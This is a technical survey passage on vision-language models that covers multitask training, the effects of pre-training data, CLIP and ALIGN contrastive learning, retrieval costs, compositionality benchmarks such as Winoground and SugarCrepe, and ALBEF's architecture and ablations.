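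Retrieval, by contrast, suffered from negative transfer, a loss on one task caused by training on another. Flickr30K gained 4.54 points from training with COCO retrieval but lost more than half of that when the other tasks were added, and COCO retrieval ended up below the copy trained on it alone. To find the source, Lu and colleagues trained the tasks in pairs. Training Flickr30K retrieval with NLVR2 cut the retrieval score by 4.13% and raised the NLVR2 score by 1.47%. Adding VQA v2 as a third task removed the loss. Whether two tasks conflict therefore depends on what else the network is learning, so the effect is hard to predict from pairs.

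Fine-tuning the joint model on one dataset at a time undid the damage to COCO retrieval, and raised the average to 69.55. With the full, uncleaned dataset for each task, the average reached 70.24, against 67.25 for copies that started from caption pre-training alone. These fine-tuned copies set new records on seven of the twelve datasets. Joint training was thus also a useful second stage of pre-training, but anyone who wanted the best scores was back to storing twelve networks. (Fine-tuning on one task can also damage a model's other abilities, which is still a problem for the general models of 2024 to 2026.)

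Lu and colleagues also checked whether one network links words to objects more consistently than two separate ones. They paired questions and referring phrases about the same photograph, and counted a pair as correct only if the model answered the question and found the object, giving more weight to pairs with more words in common. The separate networks scored 55.4%, and the joint model, which shared weights across the two tasks, scored 58.3%. The joint model still often failed at least one of the two tasks.

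### Varying the match between pre-training and task

Singh and colleagues pre-trained two networks, ViLBERT and the smaller VisualBERT, which has a single stream like UNITER. They used three sources of text and images: COCO with its captions, VQA v2 with its questions and answers, and web images from Conceptual Captions. They cut all three to the same number of examples, so that size could not explain the differences. Then they tested each network on four downstream tasks:

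- VQA v2, which shares its photographs with COCO.
- VizWiz, with 32,000 photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. The questions are of the same general kind as VQA's, but many photographs are blurred or irrelevant, and 54% of the questions are unanswerable.
- SNLI-VE, whose photographs come from Flickr, as COCO's do, but whose texts are statements to check.
- MM-IMDB, where the model assigns genres to 26,000 films from the poster and a plot outline. Neither the images nor the texts resemble any of the pre-training data.

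They ran every combination in two ways, either fine-tuning the whole network or freezing the pre-trained network and training only the head. The frozen runs test what the network had learned from pre-training. The results for VisualBERT are below. The MM-IMDB column gives the micro F1 score, which rises when the model finds more of the true genres and predicts fewer wrong ones.

| What trains on the task | Pre-training data | VQA v2 | VizWiz | SNLI-VE | MM-IMDB |
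|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | None | 68.28 | 52.45 | 75.93 | 68.14 |
| Whole network | COCO captions | 69.90 | 53.19 | 77.57 | 66.47 |
| Whole network | VQA v2 | 69.34 | 53.44 | 77.20 | 66.50 |
| Whole network | Web captions | 68.58 | 52.59 | 77.44 | 67.04 |
| Head only | None | 43.47 | 44.32 | 34.73 | 30.86 |
| Head only | COCO captions | 48.64 | 44.38 | 54.13 | 55.01 |
| Head only | VQA v2 | 60.25 | 47.23 | 56.85 | 52.01 |
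| Head only | Web captions | 48.30 | 45.20 | 48.13 | 49.65 |

With fine-tuning, the choice of pre-training data hardly matters. The best choice beats no image-text pre-training by 1.6 points on VQA v2 and 1.0 on VizWiz. The "none" rows for the whole network still start from BERT's text weights, so these gaps measure only the effect of the image-text pairs.

Freezing the network makes the differences much larger. On VQA v2, the network pre-trained on VQA data scored 60.25, nearly 12 points ahead of the other two. Singh and colleagues suggest that questions make better training material than captions because each one asks about a different detail. The simpler explanation is that the pre-training and the task used the same dataset, so the network had already been trained to fill in answers to VQA questions. The other tasks are a fairer test, and its advantage there was much smaller. It led by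 only 2 to 3 points on VizWiz, and it led the COCO version by 2.7 points on SNLI-VE.

ViLBERT did worse. With the trunk frozen, its VQA v2 score fell from 33.39 without pre-training to 30.21 after pre-training on COCO captions and 26.88 after web captions. Singh and colleagues had dropped the image-text matching objective because the same question can suit many images. The heads use the vector that this objective trains, so its absence may explain part of the poor scores with a frozen trunk.

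Film-genre classification was the only task on which fine-tuning without image-text pre-training scored higher, and it did so for both networks. The margin was at least 1.1 points for VisualBERT but as little as 0.07 for ViLBERT, which is too small to mean much. Pre-training did help VisualBERT with posters and plots, raising its score with frozen weights from 30.86 to as much as 55.01, but fine-tuning the whole network from BERT's text weights was still slightly better. One plausible reason is that plot outlines are more like the books and articles BERT was trained on than like short captions.

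Doing well at the pre-training objective did not reliably predict transfer either. Singh and colleagues compared three VisualBERT networks that had reached losses of 0.87, 0.95 and 0.99 at predicting hidden words. After fine-tuning on VQA v2, the networks with lower losses scored slightly higher, at 69.91, 69.75 and 69.43 respectively. When the networks were kept frozen, the order reversed, with scores of 48.64, 48.76 and 49.57.

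### Machine-written captions

VisualBERT scored 68.91 on VQA v2 after pre-training on all the web captions in Conceptual Captions, about ten times as much data as in the table, but 69.90 after pre-training on COCO captions. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve a model by collecting more web data, since the web has plenty of images but few good descriptions of them.

Singh and colleagues tried to fix the web images' descriptions. They trained a captioning model on COCO, used it to write new captions for the images, and pre-trained on the resulting image-caption pairs. The scores below are for fine-tuned networks.

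| Network | Captions for the web images | VQA v2 | VizWiz | SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | Original | 68.91 | 52.37 | 77.33 |
| VisualBERT | Machine-written | 68.97 | 53.04 | 77.05 |
| ViLBERT | Original | 68.38 | 52.01 | 75.67 |
| ViLBERT | Machine-written | 68.84 | 51.71 | 75.53 |

The machine-written captions did better in three of six comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.67 points, and worse in the other three, by 0.14 to 0.30. Repeated fine-tuning runs on VQA v2 varied by up to 0.18 points, so several of these differences could be noise. In this experiment, machine-written captions could replace web captions without much loss, but the evidence that they are better is weak. The machine-written captions also did not match COCO's own captions on VQA v2.

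### Size, wording and noise

Chen and colleagues' comparison for UNITER did not show whether in-domain data helped because its images were similar to those in the downstream tasks, because its captions were better or because it had more captions. Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues separated some of these factors in *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers* (2021). They pre-trained a network much like ViLBERT on six datasets and measured image retrieval, mostly without fine-tuning.

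Two of the datasets contain the same 83,000 COCO photographs, one with the usual captions and the other with sentences from people who described each image while pointing at its parts. Pre-training on the usual captions gave much better retrieval, so the wording matters even when the images are identical. To compare the wording, Hendricks and colleagues trained a language model on each pre-training set and checked how well it predicted the captions in the test sets. Among the three datasets of similar size, better prediction went with better retrieval.

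Similarity to the wording of the test captions did not fully explain how well a pre-training set worked. SBU, with a million web images, did worse than a set half its size whose text was less like the test captions. Hendricks and colleagues attribute this to noise. On average, the share of words in a text that matched objects detected in its image was 0.14 for SBU and 0.25 for the smaller set. But the share was only 0.11 for Conceptual Captions, which was one of their two best pre-training sets. Its 2.7 million images may have made up for the noise, so no single property of a dataset predicts its value.

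Dou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training End-to-End Vision-and-Language Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion with METER, a network that replaces the object detector with an image transformer. They pre-trained one version on each of four datasets and a fifth on all four together. The retrieval column gives recall at 1 on Flickr30K without fine-tuning.

| Pre-training data | Images | Captions | VQA v2 | Image retrieval |
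|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 113,000 | 567,000 | 72.95 | 46.38 |
| Visual Genome | 108,000 | 5.4 million | 73.54 | 39.24 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.1 million | 3.1 million | 73.05 | 39.84 |
| SBU | 875,000 | 875,000 | 70.14 | 21.52 |
| All four | about 4 million | about 9 million | 74.98 | 66.08 |

COCO has the fewest captions but gave the best retrieval results of any single dataset, which Dou and colleagues attribute to its similarity to the test data. Visual Genome and Conceptual Captions nearly matched or beat COCO on VQA v2, which they attribute to the size of those datasets. Pre-training on all four datasets together gave the best results on both tasks, with a lead of nearly 20 points on retrieval. Longer training may account for part of that lead. The combined scores are identical to those of METER's default version, which trained for 100,000 steps, while the single-dataset versions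 trained for 50,000.

### What was general in 2020

Fine-tuning a copy of the network for each task worked well as long as the pictures stayed familiar. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *VLUE* (2022) by writing new test questions, statements and phrases for photographs that native speakers had collected in several countries. They fine-tuned each network on the standard data and tested it on the new set without further training. ViLBERT's score fell from 72.7 to 48.4 on VQA and from 78.0 to 66.5 on NLVR2. UNITER's fell from 73.8 to 47.8 and from 80.0 to 66.6. Annotators had checked that every VQA answer was on the standard list of 3,129, so the networks could have given it. But the annotators wrote only one answer to each question, while VQA v2 collects ten, so stricter scoring may explain part of the VQA drop.

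The ranking changed as well. UNITER, whose pre-training data included COCO and Visual Genome, led ViLBERT by 1.1 points on the usual VQA images but trailed it by 0.6 points on the new ones. On grounding, UNITER fell to 36.9, against 54.9 for ViLBERT. This suggests that some of the benefit of in-domain data came from familiarity with the benchmark's photographs and did not carry over to other pictures.

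*12-in-1* added a head per task to one shared network, which also worked. But nine of its twelve datasets use photographs from COCO or Visual Genome, so its tasks vary more than its images. The network could not write captions or hold a conversation about an image.

None of these networks accepted a task described in words. The closest thing was the task token, which worked only for the twelve datasets that had one. Any other task required more training. After pre-training on captions, for example, VisualBERT scored more than 20 points lower on VQA v2 when frozen than when fine-tuned.

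## 2021: contrastive training on web images and their captions

The networks of 2019 and 2020 learned from a few million captioned images and needed further training for each new task. In early 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs and could sort photographs into any list of categories a user typed, with no further training. Its design is simpler than ViLBERT's or UNITER's. CLIP is a dual encoder, in which one network turns the image into a vector and another turns the text into a vector. The model compares only these two vectors, so the words of a caption cannot affect how CLIP processes the picture.

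### Gathering the pairs

The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, explains why existing datasets were too small. COCO and Visual Genome have about 100,000 training photographs each. The public YFCC100M collection has 100 million, but many of their titles are automatically generated file names. When the OpenAI team kept only photographs with a real English title or description, 15 million remained.

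The team therefore searched the web for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, common word pairs, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and entries from the dictionary database WordNet. The team kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

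They also compared this collection with YFCC100M by training the same small model on the filtered YFCC100M photographs and on an equal number of their own pairs. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost identical, at 29.6% for YFCC100M and 30.0% for their own data, but results on individual datasets differed widely. The YFCC100M version classified flower species with 48.6% accuracy, against 21.7% for the other, probably because people post many photographs of flowers. On car models it reached only 3.8%, against 10.9%. Accuracy on a task therefore still depended on having relevant training data. The team suspected that the main advantage of their full collection was its much larger size.

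### Why the team dropped caption prediction

The team first trained a network to write each image's caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order (a "bag of words"). Web text is hard to predict word for word because the same photograph could come with a description, a comment or a product name.

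The team then replaced word prediction with the easier task of picking out the text that belongs to each image. This made learning another four times faster, or about twelve times faster than caption prediction. The comparison measures only how quickly a model learns to classify ImageNet photographs, and other groups did make caption prediction work over the next year or so.

### The contrastive loss

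Contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart. CLIP does this in batches of 32,768 pairs. For every image and every text in the batch, the software computes the cosine similarity of their vectors and multiplies it by a scale factor. Call the result s(i, j) for image i and text j. The loss for image i is

loss = −log [ exp s(i, i) / (exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, N)) ]

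The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text among the N texts in the batch. The software also computes this quantity for each text, summing over images instead, and averages the two sets of losses, which makes the loss symmetric.

Two pairs are enough to see it work. Suppose the scaled similarities are as follows.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 1 |
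| Image 2 | 2 | 3 |

- For image 1, the probability of the right text is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) = 0.953, and the loss is 0.049.
- For image 2, it is e³/(e² + e³) = 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. The average over the images is 0.181.
- For text 1, the probability of the right image is e⁴/(e⁴ + e²) = 0.881, and for text 2 it is e³/(e¹ + e³), which is also 0.881. Each has a loss of 0.127.

The final loss is the average of 0.181 and 0.127, or 0.154. If all four similarities were equal, it would be 0.693. Most of the loss comes from image 2, whose similarity to the right text is only one point higher than its similarity to the wrong one, so training changes the weights most to widen that gap.

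The scale factor matters because cosine similarity ranges only from −1 to 1. Without scaling, even a perfect model, which scored the right text 1 and all 32,767 others −1, would give the right text a probability of about 0.0002. CLIP learns the factor along with its other weights, starting at about 14, and the team capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

The team trained both encoders from scratch. The text encoder is a transformer. For the image encoder, the team tried ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and process them like words. The vision transformers were about three times more compute-efficient than the ResNets. The largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs.

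### Classifying with sentences

To classify a photograph with CLIP, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the model picks the class whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. An ordinary classifier learns a set of weights for each class from labelled examples. CLIP uses the text vectors in place of those weights, so adding a class only requires writing another sentence. It computes the text vectors once and reuses them for every image.

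The wording of the text affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and in a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a dog. Putting class names into the template "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points.

### Results on more than 30 datasets

CLIP reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier result of this kind, from 2017. It matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs.

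The team then compared zero-shot CLIP on 27 datasets with a linear classifier trained on ResNet-50's features using each dataset's labels. CLIP scored higher on 16 of them. It led by more than 20 points at recognizing food dishes and car models, and by 14.5 at recognizing actions in videos. It trailed by more than 10 points at recognizing flower species and aircraft types.

The table shows where the largest version of CLIP at the standard image size did well and where it did badly. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the same model's vectors with the dataset's labels.

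| Dataset | What to identify | Guessing | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP's vectors with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | Dish | 1% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Oxford Pets | Breed of cat or dog | 3% | 93.5% | 95.1% |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft type | 1% | 36.1% | 69.4% |
| GTSRB | German traffic sign | 2% | 50.3% | 92.5% |
| EuroSAT | Land use in a satellite image | 10% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| PatchCamelyon | Tumour in lymph node tissue | 50% | 58.8% | 85.8% |
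| CLEVR Counts | Number of objects | 12.5% | 24.3% | 57.8% |
| KITTI Distance | Distance to the nearest car | 25% | 23.1% | 64.7% |

CLIP's vectors contained most of the information needed to classify traffic signs and satellite images, but matching them to class names did not make good use of it. On counting and distance, even classifiers trained on the vectors with labels reached only 57.8% and 64.7% accuracy, respectively, so the image encoder had not captured much of what those tasks need.

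Zero-shot CLIP also did poorly on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. It got 88% right, less than a simple classifier trained on raw pixels. The team searched the pre-training data and found almost no images resembling those in MNIST. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of poor generalisation to unfamiliar data, and relies instead on a training set so varied that little is unfamiliar.

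CLIP also makes poor use of examples. Fitting a classifier to one labelled image per class gave lower accuracy than using CLIP's sentences alone, and the OpenAI team had no good way to combine the two. By contrast, when five people sorted pet photographs by breed, their accuracy rose from 54% to 76% after they saw one photograph of each breed.

A classifier trained on CLIP's vectors with ImageNet's labels scored 85.4% on ImageNet, 9.2 points more than zero-shot CLIP. But its average accuracy was slightly lower than zero-shot CLIP's on seven other datasets that show similar objects in other ways, such as sketches and artworks. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on those datasets was up to 75% smaller for zero-shot CLIP than for ordinary ImageNet models.

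These zero-shot scores are somewhat inflated, because the team checked them repeatedly on validation sets while developing the model. Leaked test images seem to have inflated them less. In the median dataset, 2.2% of the test images also appeared in the pre-training data, and the team estimated that this overlap raised no score by more than 0.6 points. They estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computation to match the best supervised models of the time across the whole collection of datasets.

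### ALIGN: more pairs, less cleaning

A few weeks after CLIP, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) at Google tested how much cleaning such data need. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, they collected 1.8 billion images with their alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. They used a few simple rules to drop small or very elongated images, texts shared by more than ten images, and texts shorter than three words or longer than twenty. They also removed near-copies of test images. Plenty of noise remained, including texts such as "file london barge race 2 jpg".

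Their model, ALIGN, is a dual encoder trained with the same kind of symmetric loss, in batches of 16,384 pairs. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 76.4%, about the same as CLIP's. ALIGN was clearly better than CLIP at finding an image from its caption. The table gives the share of captions for which the right image came first.

| Model | Flickr30K (1,000 images) | COCO (5,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
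| CLIP, zero-shot | 68.7 | 37.8 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.7 | 45.6 |
| UNITER, fine-tuned | 75.6 | 52.9 |
| ALIGN, fine-tuned | 84.9 | 59.9 |

ALIGN equalled UNITER, a fusion encoder, on Flickr30K without training on that dataset, and beat it on both datasets after fine-tuning. More data evidently made up for the noise and the simpler design. ALIGN had 4.5 times as many pairs as CLIP and a different image network, so comparing the two cannot show that uncleaned data are better. ALIGN did less well at comparing sentences with each other, which Jia and colleagues suspect is because the loss only compares images with texts.

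### What a search costs

Dual encoders matter for search mainly because they need so little computation. Suppose people send 1,000 queries to a collection of 1 million images.

- A dual encoder processes each image once and each query once, which makes 1,001,000 passes through an encoder. It then compares every query vector with every image vector. That takes 1 billion vector products, but each one is only a few hundred multiplications.
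- A fusion encoder has no separate vectors to compare. It has to process every query together with every image, which makes 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 billion passes through the whole network.

At 1,000 passes a second, the dual encoder finishes in about 17 minutes and the fusion encoder in eleven and a half days. Because the dual encoder's image vectors can be stored, each new query needs only one more pass, while the fusion encoder needs another million. This is why Jia and colleagues call fusion encoders impractical for real search systems.

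A system can also combine the two by having the dual encoder pick the 100 best images for each query and a fusion encoder re-rank them. The fusion encoder then makes only 100,000 passes, but it cannot recover an image that the dual encoder left off the shortlist.

### CLIP's image encoder inside other models

Comparing two vectors is too simple for many tasks, and CLIP on its own did no better than chance on VQA. Shen and colleagues got much better results when they kept only CLIP's image encoder and used it to supply image vectors to MCAN, the question-answering network from 2019. The scores below are for VQA v2. For the last column, Shen and colleagues first trained the encoder further to detect objects in Visual Genome, which was standard practice for image encoders at the time.

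| Image encoder | As released | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 67.23 | 70.13 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 71.49 | 67.41 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 (larger) | 74.01 | not tested |
| CLIP vision transformer (ViT-B) | 56.18 | not tested |

CLIP's ResNet-50 beat the ImageNet version by 4.26 points without training on bounding-box annotations. Detection training raised the ImageNet encoder's score by 2.9 points but lowered that of CLIP's encoder by 4.08. Shen and colleagues suggest that a procedure designed for ImageNet encoders may not suit one trained on different data with a different method. Detection training may also have overwritten some of what CLIP had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, as fine-tuning on a narrow task can do.

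The vision transformer's result is the most surprising, because vision transformers did best in OpenAI's own tests. In captioning, it scored 58.0 on CIDEr, against 127.9 for CLIP's ResNet-50. Shen and colleagues suspect that its patch vectors carry little information about where things are. When they trained an object detector on those vectors, its average precision was 0.03, against 3.14 for an ImageNet ResNet-50. The transformer and the ResNet did equally well on a navigation task that uses one vector for the whole image, which supports this explanation. CLIP's loss is computed only from the summary vector, so it doesn't require each patch vector to describe its own part of the picture.

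### Word order and relations

Researchers soon asked whether models like CLIP use anything in a caption beyond its individual words. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The text score counts the examples in which the model picks the right caption for both images, the image score counts those in which it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score counts those in which it does both.

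A model that assigned scores at random would pass the text test 25% of the time, because it must get two independent choices right. It would pass the group test one time in six, because the two correct pairings must have the two highest of the four scores.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
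| ViLBERT | 23.75 | 7.25 | 4.75 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |

The fusion encoders in the table also did badly, so the dual-encoder design cannot be the only cause. Group scores can fall below chance when a model always scores the same image of a pair higher for both captions, because it then gets one caption right and the other wrong.

Four hundred varied examples are too few to show which relations models handle poorly. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a test with more than 50,000 cases. Some swap the two things in a relation, so that "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". Others swap attributes, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. Choosing between two captions, CLIP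 was right 63% of the time on relations and 62% on attributes. BLIP, a 2022 model that also has a fusion encoder, reached 88% on attributes but only 56% on relations expressed by verbs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. When they shuffled the words of the captions in COCO and Flickr30K, most models still retrieved the right images almost as often. Retrieval tests seldom include two captions with the same words in different orders, so a model can find the match from the words alone. Random batches of web pairs seldom include such captions either, so contrastive training rarely penalises a model for ignoring word order. OpenAI's early experiments are consistent with this explanation, because the objective worked well even when each text was reduced to a bag of words.

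To fix this, they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with harder wrong answers. Each batch also included captions with swapped nouns, adjectives or phrases, and images similar to those already in it. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 71% on attributes, and did about as well as CLIP on ordinary classification and retrieval.

### Replies to the criticism

Winoground's difficulty can explain some of the models' errors, because the test requires more than attention to word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5% of the test's examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. However, crowd workers got 85.5% of the groups right on the same examples.

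Another weakness of ARO is that some of its wrong captions, such as one in which grass eats a horse, can be rejected without seeing the image. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found that models with no access to the image beat the best vision-language models on the compositional benchmarks then in use. They built a new benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, with fluent and plausible wrong captions, and concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated the gains from remedies such as training on extra wrong captions. A model can learn to spot odd sentences instead of checking them against the image. This weakens the evidence for the remedies much more than the evidence that CLIP handles composition poorly, since CLIP did poorly even when the wording alone was enough to identify the correct caption.

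Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked where the information gets lost. They tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the attributes swapped 50% to 56% of the time. They then froze CLIP and trained a linear classifier for each object to recover its colour from the image or text vector alone, testing on combinations of colour and object absent from training. In one set of scenes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors, compared with 12% for guessing.

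So each encoder records which colour goes with which object, but the comparison between the two vectors doesn't use that information. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained a single linear transformation of the text vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers, which improved matching on ARO and SugarCrepe without changing the encoders. In a control experiment, they trained encoders only to report which attributes were present, not which object had them, and classifiers still reached 66% accuracy on the image vectors and 85% on the text vectors. High accuracy from such classifiers is therefore weaker evidence that an encoder records these pairings than it seems, at least for text.

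A 2026 theoretical paper, *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, explains why the information might not reach the comparison. Suppose the vectors for "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" both have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ to a vector for the same words with no pairing specified. Each is then at most √(2δ) from that vector, so the two are at most 2√(2δ) apart, and no image's scores for them can differ by more than that. With δ = 0.005, the limit is 0.2. Paraphrases should have similar vectors, which favours a small δ, but telling swapped captions apart requires a larger one. The paper also shows that at web scale the contrastive objective gives almost no reward for getting the pairing right.

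### Diagnoses from 2026

Most of these tests show that a model failed without showing which step failed. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, compared 15 models on the same details in two settings. In the first, the model sees a minimal caption, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and a wrong version that replaces "sofa" with "chair". In the second, the same replacement appears inside a full caption. They call accuracy in the first setting recognition. The integration gap is the share of it that disappears in the full caption:

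gap = 1 − (accuracy in full captions / recognition)

CLIP's recognition accuracy is 69.5% and its relative gap is 2.28%, so its accuracy with full captions is about 67.9%. A negative gap means that the full caption helped.

| Model | Recognition | Integration gap | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 69.5 | 2.28 | 81.0 |
| NegCLIP | 72.8 | 3.02 | 85.0 |
| CE-CLIP (also trained on hard wrong captions) | 72.6 | 3.72 | 87.0 |
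| CLIC (trained on combined images and captions) | 70.8 | −0.75 | 84.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 74.2 | 2.86 | 84.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 75.7 | −1.02 | 88.2 |
| BLIP | 80.7 | 0.70 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8 | 0.18 | 94.7 |

The dual encoders lose far more by failing to recognise single details than by having to combine them. Among the models built on CLIP, CE-CLIP gained the most on SugarCrepe, but its integration gap widened. Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, recognises details much better than the dual encoders. Gandhi and colleagues scored it by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table cannot show how much of Qwen3-VL's lead comes from processing image and text together.

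More complex captions still caused errors. Accuracy on objects fell as captions named more objects, and accuracy on attributes fell as captions named more attributes. Adding other kinds of detail made little difference. The language models did better with many objects but about as badly with many attributes.

This test's wrong captions replace a word with a new one, so a model that ignores word order can still pass. *CompoSET* (2026) compares replacing words with swapping them on the same scenes. It tests 22 encoders using Winoground's group score, where chance is 16.67%. When the wrong caption changed a colour to another colour, the encoders scored between 17.2% and 52.4%. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less. *CompoSET* concludes that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong pairing. But an encoder that always favours one of the two images would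 also score below chance, as happens on Winoground, so the result is better evidence that the encoders cannot tell the pairings apart than that they prefer the wrong one.

Newer training methods have not solved this. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026) raised CLIP's score by 14.4 points on ARO's relations but by only 5.8 on its attributes. Language models that accept images do better on swaps but are not reliable either. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), three families of these models scored above 88% when two objects exchanged attributes, but their accuracy fell sharply on more complex combinations.

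### Present encoders, with and without text

Dual encoders remain in wide use for search and as the vision encoders of larger models. Two of the best-known recent ones, both from 2025, are Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. SigLIP 2 replaces CLIP's choice among all the texts in a batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image-text pair. Its training also includes caption writing and objectives that use only the image, partly to improve the vectors for individual patches. Perception Encoder keeps a contrastive objective. Its developers found that the best vectors for many tasks come from an intermediate layer, not the output. This is consistent with the trouble Shen and colleagues had with the final patch vectors of CLIP's transformer.

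Both recognise details better than the small CLIP model in the table above, but Gandhi and colleagues found that their integration gaps rose sharply as captions grew more complex. On *CompoSET*, two large versions of SigLIP 2 had overall group scores of 14.6% and 14.7%, compared with 9.1% for a CLIP model trained on open data. All three lost 2 to 3 points with longer captions, even though these still fitted within the encoders' length limit.

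Other researchers doubt that a vision encoder needs text at all. Self-supervised training uses only images. In one common method, a network takes different crops of a picture and learns to produce matching vectors for them. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) scaled this up to 7 billion parameters and about 1.7 billion images. Its patch vectors are especially good for tasks that need a result at every point of the picture, such as segmentation and depth estimation, and work well there with the encoder frozen. A loss on one summary vector provides the least training for these tasks.

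The dispute is sharper over question answering, where encoders trained with text had long performed better. Comparisons such as Shen and colleagues' don't show why, because their CLIP encoder was trained on 400 million web images and the other encoder on 1.28 million labelled photographs. In 2025, the Web-SSL project, by researchers at Meta and several universities, trained encoders with and without text on the same web images. The image-only encoders improved more as model size and training data increased, and at several billion parameters they matched CLIP-style encoders on a broad set of question-answering tests.

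This is good evidence that much of CLIP's early lead came from its data. Language still played a part, because the web images came from a collection built by matching captions against a list of queries, much as OpenAI's was, and the encoders answered questions only after further training with a language model. An image-only encoder also cannot classify pictures from typed class names, or search them by caption, until someone trains a text encoder to match it.

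## 2021 to 2022: adding captioning so that one model can match, answer and describe

In mid-2021, anyone who wanted both image search and question answering needed two models, neither of which could write captions. A dual encoder such as CLIP could search a million images in minutes but could not answer questions about them. A fusion encoder such as UNITER answered questions well but took roughly a thousand times as long to search.

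Between July 2021 and May 2022, three models addressed this gap, all without an object detector. ALBEF put a fusion encoder on top of a dual encoder. SimVLM was trained with a single objective, to continue a caption. CoCa trained one network to match images with captions and write captions at the same time.

### ALBEF: align first, then fuse

Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) argue in *Align before Fuse* that earlier fusion encoders were hard to train. Their image vectors came from a detector and their word vectors from a language model, so the network had to learn how the two relate while also learning to combine them. The paper's model, ALBEF, separates these tasks. A 12-layer image transformer and a 6-layer text encoder first process the picture and caption independently, then six more layers let the words attend to the image patches. The text encoder is initialized from the first half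 of BERT, and the six later layers from the second half.

Pre-training adds up three losses:

- A contrastive loss compares the summary vectors of image and text before fusion. The batch has only 512 pairs, so the software also keeps a queue of 65,536 recent vectors to serve as wrong answers.
- The fusion layers predict hidden words from the picture and the rest of the caption.
- The fusion layers also judge whether an image and a text belong together. The software picks the false pairs using the contrastive scores, so that texts similar to the right one come up more often. This costs nothing extra because the scores already exist.

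Web captions make poor answer keys. If a caption says "girl" and the network predicts "woman", the usual loss treats this as just as wrong as "bicycle". ALBEF therefore keeps a second copy of the network, the momentum copy, whose weights are a running average:

copy = 0.995 × copy + 0.005 × current network

The copy changes slowly, and its predictions serve as soft targets. The loss gives a weight of 0.6 to the caption's own word and 0.4 to the copy's predictions. If the hidden word is "girl", and the copy assigns 0.5 to "girl", 0.4 to "woman" and 0.1 to everything else, the network trains towards 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for "girl", 0.16 for "woman" and 0.04 for the rest. The contrastive loss uses the same method, so the network is penalised less when another caption also fits the picture.

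Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The retrieval column shows the average of recall at 1, 5 and 10 on Flickr30K, and all scores are from fine-tuned models.

| Pre-training | Image retrieval | SNLI-VE | NLVR2 | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words and matching | 88.55 | 77.06 | 77.51 | 71.40 |
| + contrastive loss | 91.69 | 79.15 | 79.88 | 73.29 |
| + similar false pairs | 92.16 | 79.77 | 80.35 | 73.81 |
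| + soft targets in pre-training | 92.58 | 80.12 | 80.44 | 74.42 |
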